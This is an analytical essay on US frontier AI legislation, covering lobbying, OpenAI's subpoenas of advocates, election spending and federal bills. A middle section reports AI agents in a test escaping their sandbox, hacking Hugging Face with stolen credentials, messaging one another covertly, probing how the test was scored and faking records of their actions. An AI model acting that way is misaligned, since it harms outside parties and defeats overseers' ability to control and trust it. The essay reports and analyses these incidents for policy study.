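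Li's case resembles that of Hendrycks, though supporters treated hers as a scandal. Both were scientists whose professional views on the bill fitted their business interests, and that does not make either argument wrong. The working group Li later helped to lead recommended many of the transparency rules that the sponsors then put into SB 53, which also suggests that she was not simply speaking for her investors.

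### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and from Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit in which Musk was challenging OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief in that case supporting some of Musk's arguments.

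*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a report that OpenAI used the subpoena to request documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode, and communications involving Encode, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. (Mowshowitz is a strong critic of OpenAI on this subject, and he received a $200,000 gift from Tallinn in 2024.) *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that OpenAI also wanted all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI".

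Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He published his account on October 10, and *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported it the same day. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He was also annoyed that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements.

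Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said that Encode had chosen to support Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Calvin's reply that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him". Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over nothing and had heard no more by October 10.

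OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk had backed SB 1047, his company employed the president of one of the bill's sponsors as an adviser, and he was suing OpenAI. A group that files a brief in a lawsuit can also expect the other side to ask who is funding it. This justified asking about Musk's money, though Tallinn's grants to Encode don't suggest that Musk was the source. Kwon's explanation is a much weaker justification for demanding all documents about SB 53. Those documents would have shown OpenAI, which was trying to weaken the bill, how a sponsor had lobbied for it and whom the sponsor had talked to, while the bill was still before the Legislature.

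Tyler Johnston, who founded a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and his organisation as well as Encode, and that he was served at his home in Oklahoma. He wrote that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had received $31,000 from Tallinn in the 2024 round. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk if it had asked.

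Some of the strongest criticism came from people connected to OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI risked becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, objected to what she called dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work. Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena is expensive for an organisation with three full-time staff. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said had saved it thousands of dollars or more.

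### The campaign against Alex Bores

The largest sums in the dispute went into an election. In 2025, investors and executives set up a *super PAC* for the AI industry called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on a campaign as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Leading the Future says it supports regulating AI but that Congress should take the lead.

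Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, when Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the committee had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary by the middle of June 2026. The final figure passed $8 million, more than three times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on all its activities in the year of SB 1047. The advertisements said little about the RAISE Act. Many attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which one of the committee's donors had co-founded. Bores says he left the company over its work on immigration enforcement.

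Supporters of AI regulation responded with more money still. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counts over $19 million from committees backing Bores:

- more than $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC;
- $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen paid for;
- $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, which had support from AI workers and from people linked to effective altruism and AI safety.

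Employees of AI companies gave his campaign another $450,000 directly.

Much of this money also came from people with a stake in AI. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic. Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to a network around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safety rules and has received $20 million from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes two sister committees, one for Republicans and one for candidates of either party. Transformer has reported that Anthropic's donations cannot be used to influence elections, so the company's link to the advertisements is less direct than it appears. The donations can still free up more of the group's other money for campaigns. Brown and colleagues described the primary as a family feud within the AI industry, which is close to accurate.

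On June 23 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. Neither side could draw a clear lesson from the result, because Lasher had been the favourite all along. He had worked for the district's retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Hochul, and both endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent at least $10 million supporting him. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent about $18 million on Lasher's side, close to the $19 million spent on Bores's, though nothing suggests that Bloomberg spent his money because of AI.

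The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. Polls had him nine points behind in April and much closer in May. But Leading the Future did not need to change many votes to achieve its purpose. Transformer compares that purpose with that of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and taught other candidates to be careful. Bores warned that the spending would deter state and federal legislators from regulating AI. A legislator considering a frontier model bill now knows that its opponents may spend $8 million against whoever carries it, and that its supporters may spend more than twice as much in reply.

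Leading the Future did not obviously gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher supports a national halt to building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". A week later Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million in total.

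## Did the AI incidents of 2026 prove the sponsors right?

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them and confined them to an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and got in with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

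The agents took about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent assessment on August 26. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not just to steal the answers (MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*). Some also faked records of what they had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent only six days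 at OpenAI and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its Claude models had, in three cases, reached the internet by accident and broken into other organisations' systems. Meta also reported a breach. Reuters then found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Nobody outside the companies knows how many more cases there have been.

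### "We were right, and the critics were wrong"

In September, Wiener told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that people had called him and his allies "doomers" and their warnings science fiction, but "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". He also said that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode made the narrower claim that, with SB 1047 in place, California could have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that the bill would have put state AI policy two years ahead. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake, arguing that in national security you plan for an attack before it comes.

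Wiener had been more satisfied with the existing law a few weeks earlier, when he told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In February, a month after it took effect, he had said it was too soon to judge and predicted that the audits he had given up might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). By September he was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and as a candidate he had an obvious reason to say he had been right all along.

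Mission Local also asked the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 what they thought now. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation, and wanted an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, a method of training a model by rewarding it for success. He called reinforcement learning "the exact issue that caused" the incident. That is plausible, since the agents were trying to fool the system that scored them. But preferring federal rules is not a reason for California to have had none while Congress decided, and two years after the veto the country still had no comprehensive AI law.

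Newsom's office did not concede anything either. A spokeswoman pointed out that he had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September he also told state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. The hack does not support his main reason for vetoing SB 1047, that a law aimed at the largest models would miss dangerous small ones. The models that attacked Hugging Face included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, both the kind the bill was written for.

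### Which critics changed their minds?

OpenAI changed its position the most: it had opposed SB 1047 and sought exemptions from SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security so that models could not get around internal controls. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047.

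OpenAI's proposal was narrow. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not agents that secretly message one another inside OpenAI or fake their own records, which was the earliest sign of trouble. The proposal also did not bring back SB 1047's audits or its duty of reasonable care. OpenAI now supported a state requirement to monitor unreleased models, but not the bill it had fought.

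Dean Ball, who had debated Calvin in 2024, has a more ambiguous position. He served on the advisory group for a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), and has since joined OpenAI. The report's summary describes risks that used to be hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns" and supports SB 53 as a first step that needs strengthening. Ball may not agree with everything in the report, and he had never called the dangers imaginary. He objected to the timing of SB 1047 and to a state doing the regulating, and supporting the milder SB 53 is compatible with both objections.

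### Why the hack fell below SB 53's threshold

On August 10, members of two Assembly committees pressed representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic at a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told the committees the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Most of the definition of a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supports him, because three of the four kinds it lists require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and no account of the hack describes damage near the law's $1 billion threshold.

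The answer is less clear for the last kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. METR found fake records of the agents' commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and evidence that the agents had looked for ways to change or hide records of their actions. SB 53 makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED took to cover OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, and "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, so on that reading the exception does not apply.

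The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would have a better defence on this point. METR described the fakery as small in scale, and Hugging Face said the techniques were within reach of most skilled hackers, though the models worked much faster. But hundreds of agents had cooperated to escape their developer's control and attack a company, and SB 53 lists escape from control and unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. A cautious company would have reported the incident, but a company that did not could reasonably defend its decision in court.

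Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the fake records. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing also left out deception, describing SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that caused death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the deception clause.

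In 2025, Scott Wiener's office gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to disclose under the law. The hack was a loss of control and arguably a major cyberattack, so anyone relying on that description would have expected a report. But the signed text, which Wiener had narrowed to win over opponents, required a report only if there were also injuries or enormous damage.

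### Would a report have helped?

A report of the hack itself under SB 53 would have added little to what the public knew. OpenAI chose to tell the public on July 21, while SB 53 would have given it 15 days from discovery to tell the state. The state would have had to keep that report out of public records.

An earlier report might have mattered more. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who opened an investigation in September, accused the company of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR did not determine when OpenAI found out about the unauthorised behaviour. Calvin said there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when", and a duty to report deception is most useful for answering that question.

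SB 53 also has duties that don't depend on an incident, mainly that a company must follow its own safety framework. If OpenAI broke its framework in the weeks before the hack, it broke the law, even though it had nothing to report. There is no public finding that it did. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a similar accusation about an earlier release, GPT-5.3-Codex, from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed. The group said OpenAI appeared to have skipped safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

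### What SB 1047 would have required

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of it, including the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care, would have applied from January 2025, a year and a half before the hack.

Its reporting rule was broader than SB 53's. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the events that counted as an "AI safety incident" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior not requested by a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The hack fit both descriptions, and an event did not have to involve injury or deception to count.

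The event also had to "demonstrably increase the risk" of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the hack revealed an existing danger without increasing it. I would be surprised if many judges accepted this, since the agents had spent days loose on the internet attacking other people's computers. Wiener was probably right that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he was a little more confident than the bill's text justifies.

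Reporting an incident does not prevent it, and the bill's other tools were poorly suited to this case. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk exempted reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The shutdown requirement would have helped only if OpenAI had known there was something to shut down, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. A shutdown in May, when the first irregular activity appeared, could have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had judged that activity serious enough to require one.

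Calvin's claim is mainly about audits. The bill that the California Legislature passed would have required yearly audits from January 2026, so the first could have come after July. It would have checked whether OpenAI was complying with the act, including its own protocol, and an auditor might have noticed weak monitoring of agents during tests. But OpenAI's test environment failed because of a flaw that nobody had known about, and a compliance audit would probably have missed it. Calvin worded his claim carefully, saying that California "could have started" on audits, and these points don't contradict it.

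Attorney General Rob Bonta would have gained most from SB 1047. If OpenAI had broken the act and harmed Hugging Face as a result, he could have sought a far larger fine than SB 53 allows. Despite the veto, Bonta was able to open an investigation, and California subpoenaed OpenAI (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued the company on September 29 under the state's existing computer access law, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

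### What the RAISE Act would have required

New York had no frontier AI law in force in July 2026 because the chapter amendment had replaced the June 2025 text but had not yet taken effect.

The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have covered the hack most clearly. It borrowed SB 1047's types of incident, including a model acting without a user's request, but required only that the event give clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The hack would therefore have qualified even if it only revealed a danger that already existed. The ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models would not have applied, because the bill did not count testing as deployment.

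The final RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a similar hack in 2027 would raise the same dispute about deception. New York requires a report on reasonable belief alone (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*), which would help because a developer may suspect deception long before proving it.

| | In force in July 2026? | Would the company have had to report the hack? | Deadline |
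|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception clause | 15 days |
| SB 1047 as passed | No, vetoed | Probably | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | No, replaced in March 2026 | Very probably | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, final text | No, starts January 2027 | Arguable, as under SB 53 | 72 hours |

### A loss of control, but no catastrophe

The incidents refute Chamber of Progress's 2024 claim that danger from uncontrolled AI had "no basis in reality". Models acted outside the limits their developers had set and attacked companies that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI's models also cooperated and hid some of what they did. SB 1047's clause on crimes committed by a model acting alone was the bill's most speculative when Wiener wrote it. Events of that type have now happened, though on a much smaller scale than the clause required.

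In 2024, Wiener and the sponsors had based their case more on other dangers, such as bioweapons and people using AI to attack the electricity grid. The hack is no evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and it involved no human attacker. It best supports the warning that Wiener was most careful to play down.

The Hugging Face hack also falls far short of the harm that all three bills were meant to prevent. The agents got into accounts on four other services too, but OpenAI said it found no evidence of wider effects on those. A critic can fairly say that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards and told them to hack, and that the victim caught them within days. A supporter can answer that the victim caught them, not the developer, and that a hospital or a water company might have been slower. Neither argument gives a probability for a disaster that kills 50 people or costs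 $1 billion. Someone who thought such a disaster very unlikely in 2024 should now think it somewhat more likely, but the hack doesn't show how much more.

The incidents are stronger evidence for the sponsors' more modest argument, that the public should not have to depend on companies to volunteer bad news. Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI admitted one. The agents' use of the German wiki dated from May, and reporters uncovered it. OpenAI decided which questions the outside investigators could ask. These facts support mandatory reporting and independent checks whether or not a catastrophe is close.

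The incidents also test Ball's 2024 prediction that AI would give some warning before a disaster and that Congress would act on it. The warning came from a test, as he had expected. OpenAI itself called the hack a warning about the risks of more capable AI, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). By the end of September, senators of both parties had demanded documents and Hawley had held a hearing, which Sam Altman declined to attend, but Congress had not passed a law.

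## Who writes frontier AI bills now that AI companies and Congress draft their own?

By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several frontier AI bills, and Anthropic had drafted one for them. The groups behind SB 1047 and SB 53 were still campaigning, but in Washington they mostly appeared as supporters of bills that carried other people's names.

California's committee analyses name a bill's outside sponsors. Congress has no equivalent, so the groups' names appear in press releases instead. In July 2026, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Google among the endorsers of the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Google had opposed the two groups' California bill two years earlier. An endorsement shows that a group supports a bill, but it is weaker evidence that the group helped draft it than a sponsor's entry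 in a committee analysis.

Outsiders did influence at least one of the federal bills. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the most powerful models. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, he said an earlier draft had improved "thanks to input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". He did not name the advocates or say what they had changed.

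### The state audit bills

The sponsors of SB 53 lost outside audits, among other provisions, and Alex Bores lost them in New York. Illinois then enacted SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits. Encode's praise for the Illinois law shows that it wanted the audits, but not that it proposed the bill or wrote any of it.

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private organisations to check AI developers, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813's best-known advocate was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and did not sponsor SB 1047 or SB 53. Fathom has since backed the same approach in Congress. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

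Another California senator, Josh Becker, announced a Frontier AI Safety Act in October 2026. It would require large developers to devote a set share of their research to safety, publish the amount and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Becker said that AI posed an "existential risk" and compared it to boarding an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. Throughout 2024, Wiener had told people that his own bill was not about existential risk.

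### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had influenced SB 1047 by asking for amendments, but by autumn 2026 it was circulating a complete bill of its own. Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic representatives had shown the draft to lawmakers. The company told Reuters that the draft turned a policy framework published in June into legislative text (see CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

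The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The developer could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

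Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft uses language from California's recent AI laws. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, a shorter list than California's.

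Anthropic's June framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research but have little revenue, which the California and New York laws can miss.

In 2024 Anthropic's main request to Wiener was to drop broad enforcement before any harm occurred. Its own draft would let the government act before harm, but only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had a practical reason to want these limits, because in June the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

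Anthropic's draft, which uses California's wording, would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are SB 53's main subjects, so the draft would replace California's law. Anthropic wrote in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ...", which is consistent with the draft if the federal law is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

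### What the groups ask for

The AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter dated September 16 in which it and nineteen other organisations told the Senate's party leaders what a federal AI law must contain. The signatories included the Action Fund, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Project Action, which is the national counterpart of the fourth California sponsor. Bores signed as an individual.

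The signatories wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards. They wanted compulsory independent audits, and independent evaluation of models before companies release them or use them internally. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

This is more than the same groups had asked of California. SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework, and even the final SB 1047 let developers choose their own tests. The 2026 letter also used stronger language, saying that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", whereas the sponsors' 2025 letter for SB 53 did not mention extinction. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed the 2026 letter. Their support makes the belief harder to dismiss as fringe, although organisations often sign coalition letters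 for the demands and pay less attention to the preamble.

Other campaigners wanted far more than the sponsors of SB 1047, who by comparison were asking for ordinary product regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

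### What the federal bills would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on June 4. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's frontier provisions drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. For three years, the draft would also have displaced state laws on how companies develop AI models.

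Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised this pre-emption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called tying the states' hands "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the pre-emption.

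Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on July 23. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). These areas cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law do. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

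Trahan reversed this in November. Her revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Obernolte did not sign on to the revision.

Two more proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revision and finds that none of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws.

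| | Who checks the models | Power over a dangerous model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | The department asks a federal judge to halt it | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent organisations licensed by the department | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development if the risk is imminent | Bars new state duties in the same three areas |
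| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block it | Overrides weaker laws only |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without government approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block release | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the demands in the coalition's letter because it would require models to meet standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the demand the signatories put first. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

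The groups got what they wanted on state law in all three bills, but their letter is probably not the main reason. Unions and consumer groups had objected since June. Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, had said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. Democrats also won both houses of Congress on November 3, 16 days before Trahan published the outline of her revision, so they had less reason to trade state laws for Republican votes.

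The question is still unsettled. In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers still had not agreed on pre-emption, and President Trump opposed anything that might slow the industry.

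### Which of SB 1047's ideas came back, and who brought them?

The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that state legislators had moved from liability towards transparency after Newsom's veto. The 2026 federal proposals moved partly back towards liability. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a *duty of care*, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This is close to SB 1047's central duty. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which resembles the automatic liability Wiener says he kept out of his bill.

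The power to block a release also returned, and the federal government's own conduct is the most likely influence. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Many people in the AI safety community had wanted licensing in 2024, as Nathan Calvin acknowledged at the time, but SB 1047's sponsors did not get it into the bill. A senator later proposed it, but that doesn't show that the sponsors persuaded him.

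Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced in July with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, revives SB 1047's shutdown requirement. It uses a similar threshold, more than $100 million of computation at American cloud prices, and adds a revenue test. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Like SB 53, the bill has a gap in its coverage of testing. It covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it would probably not have counted.

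Audits have the most complicated history. An Assembly committee, not the sponsors, proposed making them compulsory in SB 1047. They were added to SB 53 at another committee hearing, but Wiener took them out. Since then, Illinois has required them, Anthropic has put regular outside evaluation in its draft, and Senator Maria Cantwell has called for independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported audits. Encode and the Action Fund both asked for audits, but with so many other supporters,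 the idea's return can't be attributed to either group.

The clearest trace of the California bills in Congress is the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The July text, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), defines it almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds and the same condition that the harm come from a single incident. The June draft lacked that condition, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out, so the bill moved closer to California's text between June and July.

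The sponsors of SB 53 can claim some credit for this, since they promoted the law that Congress copied. But their version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people. The Assembly's privacy committee introduced the figure of 50, which Anthropic adopted and the FRONTIER Act also uses.
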